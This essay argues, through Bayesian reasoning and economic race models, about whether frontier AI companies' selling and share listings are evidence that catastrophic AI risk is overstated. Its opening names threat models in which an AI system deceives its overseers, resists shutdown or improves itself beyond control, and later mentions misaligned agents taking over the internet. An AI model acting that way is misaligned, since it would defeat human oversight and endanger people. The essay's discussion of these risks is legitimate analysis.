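# Does commercial behaviour by AI companies count as evidence that catastrophic AI risk is absent?

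## The argument and the companies it is about

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes deaths on a civilisational scale or a permanent loss of human control. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes three ways this could happen: people could use AI to design biological weapons or cripple infrastructure, an autonomous system could deceive its overseers and resist shutdown, or AI could begin to improve AI faster than people can follow. Researchers call the third recursive self-improvement. It worries many of them most because it could produce superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at most intellectual work. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches people at most of that work. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence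 permanently if developers build it without better alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its makers intend. In that case, Christiano wrote, "most people could die."

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. In May 2023 their heads, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* reprints the statement.

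### The business at the end of 2026

Commercial conduct means what a company does to earn money and raise capital, such as selling, advertising, hiring and listing shares. The frontier developers now do all of this on a very large scale.

*OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI ended November 2026 with annualised revenue of $50 billion. This figure is partly a forecast, because it combines what active subscriptions bring in over a recent month or quarter with a yearly projection of what customers will pay for usage. Annualised revenue had barely moved in two months and was about 20% below the company's target. NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* estimates that advertising in ChatGPT brings in money at a rate of about $3 billion a year, which is about 6% of annualised revenue. OpenAI made an operating loss of $13.5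 billion in its latest quarter and plans to list its shares.

Anthropic, which dominates sales to businesses, listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, had set the previous record in June. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reports that Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier.

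Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That is roughly thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. A company with obligations of that size has a strong reason to keep sales growing, whatever its staff believe about the danger of AI.

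### The dispute of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a large body of text. In a series of posts on X he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...", and added that this was not a marketing stunt.

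Two senior colleagues agreed with him in public, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads its research on overseeing powerful models, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned.

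Coxon told Axios that he gave up his Anthropic equity by leaving two months before any of it would have vested, though he still holds equity in OpenAI (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). He was not the first insider to raise the alarm. In July more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers, including co-founders of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, had signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts the Coxon episode as at least the fifth notable resignation or mass statement over safety since 2023. It stood out because his post passed 100 million views within days, while a very similar one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, had drawn 6.1 million. Lichtenberg rightly warns against drawing conclusions from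 this difference, since a false warning can spread in the same way as a true one.

Much of that audience did not believe that the insiders meant it. The blogger Sean Goedecke collected people's explanations in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*. Some thought the warnings were a campaign for regulation, self-promotion, or a way to lift the share price. Others reasoned that anyone who truly believed this would be bombing data centres instead of posting about it. Talking Points Memo, an American political news site, noticed mostly left-leaning critics of AI responding, "I don't buy it". The technology newsletter Big Technology complained that only two opinions were getting attention, one that AI has a good chance of killing everybody and the other that the warnings are just marketing.

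Both sides could cite what the companies did next. On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging the whole industry to slow down. On 26 October Anthropic published its prospectus for prospective shareholders. Its shares were trading ten weeks after Coxon's resignation, and Amodei marked the day with a message about the risk of losing control of powerful systems and the company's resolve not to bend to "business or political pressure". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes the message at length.

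### The argument in five steps

The argument from commercial conduct is the inference from all this selling to the conclusion that catastrophic AI risk is absent or overstated. People usually make it in a single sentence. Spelled out, it runs like this:

1. A developer that believed its product might cause a catastrophe would not build and sell it like an ordinary company.
2. The frontier developers do build and sell it like ordinary companies.
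3. So they do not believe that it might cause a catastrophe.
4. They are best placed to know.
5. So the risk is absent or overstated.

Steps 1 to 3 are logically valid. If a worried developer would not behave this way, and these developers do, then they are not worried. The inference from their beliefs to the size of the risk is weaker, because experts can be wrong. The conclusion in step 5 could be false even if every earlier step were true.

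"Its product" could mean the models on sale now or a later system that improves itself, and both Hubinger and Coxon fear the later system. NDTV's *AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End* reports that Hubinger, in the same exchange in which he gave his 10% figure, said the risk from present models is low. Coxon made the same distinction on CNN, saying that "right now there's no risk of extinction", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Selling Claude subscriptions in 2026 is therefore consistent with their stated beliefs, because neither man thinks the Claude on sale will kill anyone.

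A defender of the argument can fairly reply that today's sales help to pay for future models, and that the developers are open about where they want to go. Mowshowitz (2026), who went through the prospectus line by line in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that recursive self-improvement is Anthropic's core business plan. This amends the first step to the claim that a developer that believed its *future* products might cause a catastrophe would not be raising $81 billion to build them. Whether that is true depends on what a company would do if it feared a catastrophe but expected rivals to carry on without it, which is how Coxon describes the mood at Anthropic. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, thinks the obvious course is to stop.

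The claim that the developers behave like ordinary companies is mostly right, but few companies tell investors that their technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic's prospectus does, and it acknowledges that people inside the company share the concern (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Mowshowitz was struck by how briefly the prospectus mentions existential risk, and thought Anthropic was trying to sound as much like a normal company as possible. These readings are compatible, because the statement about humanity is highly unusual but takes up little of a 335-page filing.

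"They do not believe it" also covers many people, whose beliefs may differ. Coxon thought that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed the stakes, whereas people at Anthropic understood them well. If he is right, the claim may be roughly true of OpenAI's staff and false of Anthropic's, although the two companies sell similar products in similar ways.

The argument also relies on the claim that the developers are best placed to know. Since the developers say, with some variation, that the danger is real, anyone who uses the argument has to trust their knowledge while setting aside their testimony. That position is coherent, because people do lie, and their actions can be better evidence than their words. But if the developers know best and are also sincere, the same premise supports the opposite conclusion.

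One variant of the argument holds that the companies would not bother with advertisements if powerful AI were near. Another holds that the warnings are marketing, meant to make the product look powerful and the company valuable.

### Three conclusions that people run together

People who find the argument persuasive tend to shift between three claims: that the leaders are insincere, that the risk is smaller than they say, and that there is no risk. These claims are largely independent, and people in the September dispute held them in nearly every combination.

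Newport and Goedecke both believe that the people warning of AI catastrophe are sincere, but neither thinks this settles how large the danger is. Newport is furious with the Anthropic researchers for meaning what they say. He rejects their forecast because he does not think that agents built on today's language models can become superintelligent or create an existential risk on their own, though he does expect them to do serious damage. Goedecke argues that people who have spelled out the same fear for two decades deserve to be treated as sincere. He admits that extinction seems to him "too silly to credit", though he is torn about it.

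The opposite combination, distrusting the leaders and greatly fearing the technology, is just as coherent. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, accepts that cynicism about technology executives has its place but still argues that racing ahead with AI is likely to get everyone killed. It also points out that leaders can understate the risk as well as exaggerate it, which sceptics tend to miss. In 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Before Congress in 2023 he left that threat out and included privacy and disinformation among his areas of concern. Coxon similarly wrote that executives soften their language in the press and express fear in private. If he is right, catching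 the leaders in a falsehood would be a reason to think the risk is larger than they say.

Talking Points Memo reports that Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do soon but also finds the account plausible and disturbing. This suggests he considers the risk overstated but not absent.

Catastrophic AI risk could be greatly overstated and still be far from absent. Insiders and prominent researchers have given high estimates. According to Axios, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%, and Musk has gone as high as 20%. Amodei has spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which is a broader event than extinction. If the true chance of extinction is 1%, Hinton has overstated it at least tenfold, but a 1% chance of killing about eight billion people still amounts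 to 80 million expected deaths. Even a one-in-a-million chance amounts to 8,000. Evidence that lowers the probability from, say, 15% to 3% would show that the risk is overstated, but showing that it is absent for practical purposes would take evidence that lowers it by several more orders of magnitude.

Big Technology objects that all such percentages are guesswork presented as mathematics. The objection is reasonable, since nobody has a record of past superintelligences from which to calculate a rate, but it applies as much to a confident zero as to a confident 10%.

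Calling the risk "overstated" also requires specifying which statement overstates it. Hubinger gave a number, while Anthropic's prospectus contains the phrase about humanity, which Mowshowitz thinks plays the danger down "quite a lot". A reader who put the chance of extinction at 3% could fairly say that Hubinger's figure was too high and the prospectus too mild.

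## When conduct counts as evidence

An observation is evidence for a claim if it is more probable when the claim is true than when the claim is false, and evidence against the claim if it is less probable. The likelihood ratio, which is the first probability divided by the second, measures how strong the evidence is. If the ratio is exactly 1, the observation is irrelevant to the claim.

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, connects this ratio to what a person should believe afterwards. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The probability before the observation is the prior and the probability after it is the posterior, and the rule is:

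posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) has an example based on American death rates. A randomly chosen American who was alive on 1 January 2000 had about a 0.87% chance of dying during the year. Of the Americans who died that year, 57% were at least 75 years old, compared with about 5.6% of those who survived it. The likelihood ratio is about 10, so learning that the person was at least 75 raises the chance that they died to 8.2%.

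People use the word "evidence" both for something that raises the probability of a claim and for something that makes the claim probable. For example, a person's age can be strong evidence that they died, even if they probably survived. Philosophers have repeatedly had to point out this difference, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on confirmation. Someone can therefore be right that AI companies' commercial conduct is evidence of a lower risk and wrong to conclude that the risk is low.

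Companies have sold dangerous things before, but their conduct can still be evidence about AI risk. If they are even slightly more likely to sell AI when it is safe than when it is dangerous, then selling it is some evidence of safety, and ignoring that evidence is a mistake, though perhaps a very small one. The strength of the evidence depends on the size of that difference. To lower the probability of a serious risk from 10% to 0.1%, selling would have to be more than a hundred times as probable without such a risk as with one, a likelihood ratio of about 0.009.

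If AI developers would be more likely to stop in a dangerous world, the fact that they have not stopped is evidence against danger, despite the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". The strength of that evidence depends on how probable a stop would have been. Similarly, a palaeontologist who finds no fossil midway between two species has learned little about whether they share an ancestor if only one such creature in a hundred leaves a fossil that anybody finds. Finding none after a thorough search of a complete record would be stronger evidence against a shared ancestor.

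Even if leaders who feared a catastrophe would almost certainly not sell, it doesn't follow that leaders who do sell almost certainly don't fear one. The inference would be valid, as an instance of modus tollens, if "almost certainly" were replaced with "certainly". But the philosopher of science Elliott Sober argues in *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning* (2002) that modus tollens has no probabilistic counterpart. A hypothesis can make an observation very improbable without being improbable itself, because the alternatives may make the observation just as improbable. Anthropic's listing, for example, was the largest on record, which is extremely improbable for any company, whether or not its leaders fear their product. To learn anything about their fears from the listing, we have to compare how probable it would be in each case.

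### From conduct to belief, and from belief to fact

The argument from commercial conduct uses what companies do as evidence of what their leaders believe, and what the leaders believe as evidence of what is true. Both steps can be weak, and a little algebra shows how they combine.

Let R be the claim that AI on its present course carries a serious risk of catastrophe. Let B be the claim that the leaders of the frontier developers believe R, and let C be their commercial conduct. P(C|R) means the probability of C if R is true. If the risk is real, the leaders either believe in it or they do not, so the probability that they sell is a weighted average of the two cases:

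P(C|R) = P(C|B) × P(B|R) + P(C|not B) × P(not B|R)

The same reasoning applies if the risk is not real:

P(C|not R) = P(C|B) × P(B|not R) + P(C|not B) × P(not B|not R)

The probability that worried leaders sell, P(C|B), is the same in both lines. This assumes that the truth about the risk affects what leaders do only through their beliefs. That is roughly right, with an important exception discussed below.

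Here is an example with made-up numbers. Suppose that leaders would believe in a serious risk 70% of the time if it were real, and 40% of the time if it were not, since people can also frighten themselves over nothing. Suppose that worried leaders would carry on selling with probability 0.9 and unworried leaders with probability 0.99. Then:

P(C|R) = 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.99 × 0.3 = 0.927

P(C|not R) = 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.954

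The likelihood ratio is 0.927 / 0.954, or about 0.97. A person who began with a 10% probability that the risk is serious should end with about 9.7%. (This is the probability that R is true. It is not a probability of extinction like Hubinger's.)

Most of the dispute is about the 0.9, so the table changes only that number. The last column shows what the same person should think if the leaders stopped selling.

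| Chance that worried leaders sell anyway | Likelihood ratio of selling | Probability of serious risk if they sell | Probability of serious risk if they stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 9.7% | 15.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 6.7% | 16.1% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 5.3% | 16.1% |

The bottom row shows the result if no worried company would ever sell, an assumption that favours the argument. Selling then proves that the leaders are not worried, but the probability of a serious risk still falls only from 10% to 5.3%, because leaders in this example fail to believe in a real risk 30% of the time.

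This is an instance of a general limit. As long as worried leaders are no more likely to sell than unworried ones, the likelihood ratio of selling cannot be lower than P(not B|R), the chance that leaders would miss a real risk. In a dangerous world, the probability of selling is at least P(C|not B) × P(not B|R), because unworried leaders alone contribute that much. In a safe world, it is at most P(C|not B). Dividing the first bound by the second gives a minimum ratio of P(not B|R). So if there is a 5% chance that leaders would overlook a real danger, their selling cannot lower a 10% probability of danger below about 0.55%, however reliably worried leaders stop. Lowering it to 0.1% would require leaders who miss a real danger less than 1% of the time.

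AI companies sell subscriptions, place advertisements, sign leases, hire salespeople and list shares. Even together, these acts can lower the estimate of risk only so far, because they are all signs of the same thing, the leaders' state of mind. In the example, a hundred of them would make it practically certain that the leaders are not worried, but that would lower the estimate only from 10% to the 5.3% in the bottom row. If each act were instead independent evidence about the risk, with a ratio of 0.97, a hundred of them would lower it to about 0.5%.

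### Which numbers each side would change

Someone who finds the argument persuasive will want to lower P(C|B), on the grounds that sane people do not sell what they think might kill everyone. They will probably also think insiders are well informed, and so raise P(B|R) and lower P(B|not R). Suppose worried leaders sell with probability 0.05, and leaders believe in the risk 95% of the time when it is real and 10% of the time when it is not. Their selling then lowers the probability of a real risk from 10% to 1.2%. On those numbers the argument is strong and the reasoning is valid.

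Both links have to hold, however. If the leaders are very well informed but P(C|B) returns to 0.9, the 10% falls only to 9.3%. If P(C|B) stays at 0.05 but the leaders are right less often, as in the original example, it falls to 5.7%.

A critic of the argument can therefore attack either link. The critic can argue that worried leaders would sell almost as readily as unworried ones, for instance because they expect rivals to go ahead without them. Newport's view that the obvious course is to stop does not settle this, since P(C|B) depends on what worried leaders would do, and people often fail to take the obvious course. The critic can also argue that leaders' beliefs about AI have little to do with the truth. If leaders would be worried 70% of the time whether or not the risk is real, the ratio is 1 for any value of P(C|B), and their conduct is no evidence.

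This second objection is awkward for some sceptics. Sceptics often dismiss the warnings of Coxon and Hubinger by saying that people who work on AI all day talk each other into believing in its power, so outsiders can learn nothing from their fear. That may be correct, but it would make insiders' lack of fear uninformative too, and there would then be no point in inferring their beliefs from their sales figures. Sceptics who take this view should argue from direct evidence about the technology instead.

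The ratio can also exceed 1, because the formula doesn't require worried leaders to be less likely to sell. People who think AI is powerful enough to be dangerous may also think it is powerful enough to be extremely profitable, or may want to lead because they trust nobody else to. If worried leaders sold with probability 0.9 and unworried ones with probability 0.8, selling would raise a 10% probability to 10.3%. Whether selling is evidence for or against catastrophic risk, and how strong that evidence is, therefore depends on how companies behave.

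### Screening off

Suppose a friend comes home from the doctor with antibiotics. The prescription is evidence that the doctor thinks your friend has a bacterial infection, and the doctor's opinion is evidence that there is one. If the doctor then tells you that it is probably a virus and that the antibiotics are a precaution, the prescription no longer gives you any reason to suspect bacteria, because you now know what the doctor thinks. The doctor's opinion screens off the prescription, meaning that once you know the opinion, the prescription makes no further difference to the probability of a bacterial infection.

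The formula for selling has the same structure. If the risk affects leaders' conduct only through their beliefs, an outsider can never learn more about the risk from the conduct than from the beliefs themselves. In the example above, learning that the leaders are unworried has a likelihood ratio of 0.3 / 0.6, or 0.5, and learning that they are worried has a ratio of 0.7 / 0.4, or 1.75. The ratio for anything the leaders do lies between those two figures.

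In *Dwindling Confirmation* (2014), the philosophers William Roche and Tomoji Shogenji proved a companion result. If E supports H1, H1 supports H2, and H1 screens off E from H2, then E supports H2 less than it supports H1, provided that no step is a strict logical entailment. Philosophers disagree about how to measure support, but the result holds on all thirteen main measures that Roche and Shogenji list. In one of their examples, Smith reports that a miracle occurred. His report raises the probability of the miracle, perhaps only slightly, and the miracle would raise the probability that God exists, but the report supports God's existence less than it supports the miracle.

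In the made-up example, selling is 1.1 times as probable if the leaders are unworried as if they are worried, so it is weak evidence about what they believe. It is even weaker evidence about the risk itself, because it is only 1.03 times as probable without a serious risk as with one. Knowing that the leaders are unworried would be stronger evidence of safety, since that is twice as probable without a serious risk as with one.

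Learning that someone believes something can be evidence that it is true. Roche gives an example in *Evidence of evidence is evidence under screening-off* (2014). The head of department has announced by email that a meeting is at 4:30, but you then learn that John, a colleague you trust, believes it is at 3:30. You do not know what John knows, but he usually has good grounds for his beliefs, so you should take 3:30 more seriously than before. Perhaps someone has moved the meeting, or the email had a typing error. The leaders of AI companies may be like John, since they see research that outsiders do not. But the inference depends on John's habit of believing only what his evidence supports, and the example does not establish whether AI executives have this habit.

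Once John forwards you the new announcement, his opinion hardly matters any more. Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) makes the same point with a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. If you have only their word, it is reasonable to believe the geologist far more readily. But when a speaker gives the full reasoning and references, you can judge those directly, and the speaker's standing matters much less. This depends on how fully the reasons are available and how well the listener can judge them. With AI, it is hard both to get the full reasons and to judge them.

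Without screening off, one fact can support a second, and the second a third, even though the first rules out the third. Roche and Shogenji give the example of a card drawn from an ordinary pack. Learning that the card is a heart doubles the probability that it is a red jack, from 1 in 26 to 1 in 13, and learning that it is a red jack doubles the probability that it is a diamond, from 1 in 4 to 1 in 2. But a heart cannot be a diamond. This happens because learning that the card is a heart changes the probability that it is a diamond even if we already know that it is a red jack.

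Commercial conduct may also affect the risk itself, because sales and share issues pay for the computing that trains the next model. This makes no difference if R is a claim about how dangerous the technology would be in anybody's hands, since selling a chatbot does not change that. But if R is a claim about how likely a catastrophe is in the world as it stands, selling helps to bring more powerful systems closer and may raise the probability of the catastrophe it is supposed to be evidence against. Part of the money also pays for safety research, which lowers that probability. Both effects are separate from any evidence that selling provides about the leaders' state of mind.

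### What stopping would have shown

The last column of the table follows from a law that binds both sides of the dispute. If seeing the companies sell lowers your probability that the risk is serious, then seeing them stop would have to raise it. In symbols:

P(R) = P(R|C) × P(C) + P(R|not C) × P(not C)

The prior is the average of the possible posteriors, each weighted by how likely you thought the outcome that leads to it was. In the second row of the table, the chance of selling is about 95.1%, so the average is 0.951 × 9.7% + 0.049 × 15.0%, or about 10%, which matches the prior.

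Yudkowsky named the law in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). He has a side in the argument about AI, but the law is simple arithmetic and does not depend on his position. His example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and published an attack on the trials in 1631. In those trials, a bad life counted as evidence of guilt, and so did a good life, because witches were said to try to seem virtuous. Fear and calm in prison were both treated as proof. Anyone who watched a single trial would have heard only one argument from each pair, and it might have sounded reasonable.

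The psychologist Robyn Dawes, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, pointed out the same pattern in forensic psychiatry. A psychiatrist may take a child's report of abuse as evidence that the father is guilty, and also take a denial as evidence of guilt, on the theory that violence has frightened the child into silence. Dawes thought this inconsistent, and the encyclopedia calls it "heads I win, tails you lose". A psychiatrist who had strong grounds for suspicion beforehand could consistently think the father *probably* guilty after either answer, but could not consistently become more confident of his guilt whichever answer the child gave.

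A sceptic who is nearly sure that AI poses no catastrophic risk can remain nearly sure whatever AI companies do. But if the sceptic counts each new product launch as further evidence against the risk, then they would have to count it as evidence for the risk if a frontier developer shut down its training runs and gave up its revenue. Some sceptics would probably say that such a company had run out of money or was staging a stunt. If they would say that about every possible shutdown, then for them both shutting down and continuing to sell have a likelihood ratio of 1, so neither is evidence about the risk.

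The same reasoning applies to people who are worried. Anyone who would treat a voluntary shutdown as strong evidence of danger has to accept that carrying on is some evidence against it, though it may be very weak. If a shutdown was always unlikely, its absence can move the estimate only slightly, while its occurrence could move it a lot. This is why the estimate in the second row of the table falls by about a quarter of a percentage point when the companies sell but would rise by five points if they stopped. Somebody who was 95% sure that Anthropic would go ahead with its listing should have learned almost nothing about the danger when it did.

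If an observation is evidence for a claim, its absence is evidence against that claim, and this applies to what companies say as well as what they do. If a company's warnings are evidence that the danger is exaggerated, because they make the product sound powerful, then its silence must be evidence that the danger is real. Few people who dismiss the warnings as marketing would accept this, and most would take silence as a sign that there was nothing to warn about. They can consistently say that the warnings are not evidence either way, with a likelihood ratio of 1. People who fear AI can make the same error in the other direction, by treating an executive's warnings as evidence of danger and an executive's reassurances as evidence that the danger is being hidden.

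A company can sell and say nothing, sell and warn, slow down, or stop. Probability theory requires only that the posteriors for these outcomes, weighted by how likely each outcome is, average to the prior. A reader can therefore consistently think that selling in silence would lower the probability of a serious risk, that stopping would raise it, and that selling while warning leaves it about the same. Anthropic sold while warning, since Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown before the company listed its shares. A reader who counts the listing as evidence against the danger should also count the essay, at whatever weight it deserves.

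## Would a company that saw the danger stop?

The argument from commercial conduct works only if worried companies are much more likely to stop than unworried ones. Cal Newport has made a forceful case for expecting this. In June 2026 Anthropic published a report on the possibility of AI agents improving themselves beyond human control. In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport compared the report to Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, but that it could do nothing about it while less cautious carmakers existed.

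He then argued that if the companies truly believe their products might lead to widespread harm, the only moral response is to stop at once and use everything they have to try to stop every other laboratory. If they do not believe it, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders, which he considers equally monstrous.

Both halves of the dilemma are moral judgments about the companies, and Newport may be right about both. But concluding that "they do not believe it" also requires predicting that companies that ought to stop would stop. People who make that prediction usually also suspect executives of terrifying the public for profit, and anyone who thinks executives are that cynical cannot rely on them being too decent to risk a catastrophe for profit. As one of Newport's readers commented, his paragraph on sincere companies could have described fossil fuel producers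 in the 1970s. By September, Newport had accepted that the people at Anthropic meant what they said, and was angry that they carried on.

The comparison with Ford is also misleading in one respect. Ford could stop the fires by withdrawing a truck that caught fire, but if Anthropic stopped, a rival might still build a superintelligence that nobody could control, leaving everyone in much the same danger. Whether this excuses Anthropic is debatable, but a worried company is less likely to stop if stopping would do little to reduce the danger.

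### What a choice reveals

Economists infer what people want from what they choose, a method called revealed preference. A shopper who can afford either tea or coffee, and buys tea, presumably prefers tea. Inferring beliefs from choices is harder. Someone who leaves home without an umbrella may expect a dry day, not mind getting wet, or not own an umbrella. An observer can infer the belief from the choice only if they already know the person's aims and options.

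The same is true of the head of an AI company. Let b be the benefit that the leader expects from continuing, L the loss that the leader would count if a catastrophe happened, and Δp the amount by which the leader thinks continuing raises the probability of catastrophe. A leader who weighs these things continues if

b > Δp × L

An outsider who sees the company continue learns something about this inequality. But the total probability of catastrophe, p, does not appear in it.

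Suppose, with invented numbers, that one company's leader expects a 20% chance of catastrophe if only this company stops, 20.5% if it continues, and 2% if every developer stops. Another leader thinks AI is nearly harmless, and expects no chance of catastrophe if the company stops and 0.5% if it continues. In both cases, continuing adds half a percentage point of risk. If the two leaders have the same aims, they face almost the same choice and will probably make it the same way. The choices differ slightly because the first leader has about a one in five chance of not surviving to benefit from the profits. Still, an outsider would see both companies selling the same subscriptions and shares, although the first leader thinks a catastrophe is 41 times as likely as the second does.

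None of this makes continuing acceptable. Adding half a percentage point to the chance that all eight billion people die means 40 million more expected deaths. Newport could fairly call a company monstrous for doing that, but the company would still be sincere about the danger.

### Racing

In a race, each developer continues because it expects the others to, which makes Δp small. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), when few people outside their field took the idea seriously.

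In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

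Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. They all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, two things change:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s, and losing to an equally careful rival is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the expected gain is εse/μ.
- It runs an extra risk of disaster, ε, in the cases where it would have won anyway. This costs ε/n.

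Teams keep cutting safety until the gain from cutting further equals the harm, which happens at s = μ/(en). The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

In the model, when μ = 1 and enmity (e) = 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take every precaution and the risk falls to zero, but five teams still run a 60% risk. Every team knows exactly how dangerous its project is, and none thinks any outcome is worse than disaster. For the teams that still accept a risk, P(C|B), the probability that a worried leader carries on, is 1.

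The teams in this model choose once and cannot react to each other, whereas real companies can watch their rivals and change course. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, model two companies that can react to each other. Each chooses how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading company gets ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that ends their profits. If the risk is low, the only stable outcome is that both race. If it is intermediate, racing and holding back are each stable. If it is high, racing is no longer stable.

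This limits how much of the companies' behaviour the race can explain. The companies in the model ignore everyone else's losses, yet they slow down when the danger is great enough. On this evidence, companies that race probably do not think the danger is extreme. This is the best support economic theory offers for the argument from commercial conduct.

However, this result depends on each company being able to see what the other is doing and trusting it to respond. Fudenberg and Koh found that holding back is harder to sustain when companies can build up hidden capabilities before releasing them. In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), they considered two companies that each prefer to stop if the other does, but each learns of the other's decision late and suspects that it might never stop. When trust is low enough, both race until disaster strikes. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared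 Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further, with a model in which the advantage of arriving first leads players to race however large the catastrophe. The intuition is that if a player expects to suffer the loss whoever wins, the loss gives it no reason to let someone else win.

Whether an AI company would stop therefore depends as much on how far it trusts its rivals as on how worried it is. The employees' open letter of July 2026, which Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, mentions "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Trust in Chinese developers is probably lower still. The companies may be wrong about the race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing faces severe problems as a national strategy even if one accepts much of its advocates' outlook. But a mistaken belief that they need to race would explain the companies' conduct as well as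 a correct one.

### Whose losses count

Most of the harm from a catastrophe would be an externality, meaning it would fall on people other than those who decide, and this makes L small. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so the economist Charles Jones (2025) reasons in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. Avoiding a 0.5% risk is then worth $50,000 each, or about $17 trillion for 340 million Americans. At the same risk, the owners of a company worth $2 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value when it listed, would expect to lose 0.5% of it, or $10 billion. As shareholders, they would bear about 1/1,700 of the expected loss to Americans, and a smaller share of the loss worldwide.

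Executives would also die in an extinction, but by the same calculation the extra half point of risk costs each of them $50,000. Even if they value their lives a hundred times as highly as the government does, the cost is $5 million, which is little to the founder of a company of this size.

Jones asked how much society should spend on reducing the danger. He found that at least 1% of GDP a year was justified in most of the scenarios he considered, without counting future generations. A company that counted only its own losses would spend far less, even if it judged the danger accurately.

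Limited liability reduces L again, because shareholders can lose no more than they invested. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A $2 trillion company could in principle pay for that, so fear of lawsuits gives it a reason to be careful. But no company could pay the damages for a hundred million deaths, and after an extinction there would be nobody to sue. Amodei wants developers to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, but does not think liability is enough to ensure safety. Mowshowitz agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that the incentives do not line up.

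### What the benefits could justify

A leader could also count everybody's losses in full and still continue, if b were large enough. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked how much extinction risk a benevolent planner should accept for the benefits AI might bring. In one version, AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year, but there is a one-off chance that it kills everyone immediately. The table shows the highest chance of extinction the planner should accept, which depends on γ, a measure of how quickly extra income loses its value to people. When γ is about 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing. When γ is 2 or more, wellbeing has an upper limit, however high income rises.

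| γ | AI only speeds up growth | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

The figures in the right-hand column are much higher because longer lives, unlike extra income, do not become less valuable as people get richer. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and has written that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Someone who expects such cures could put the risk of extinction at 20%, care about everyone equally, and still think it right to go ahead.

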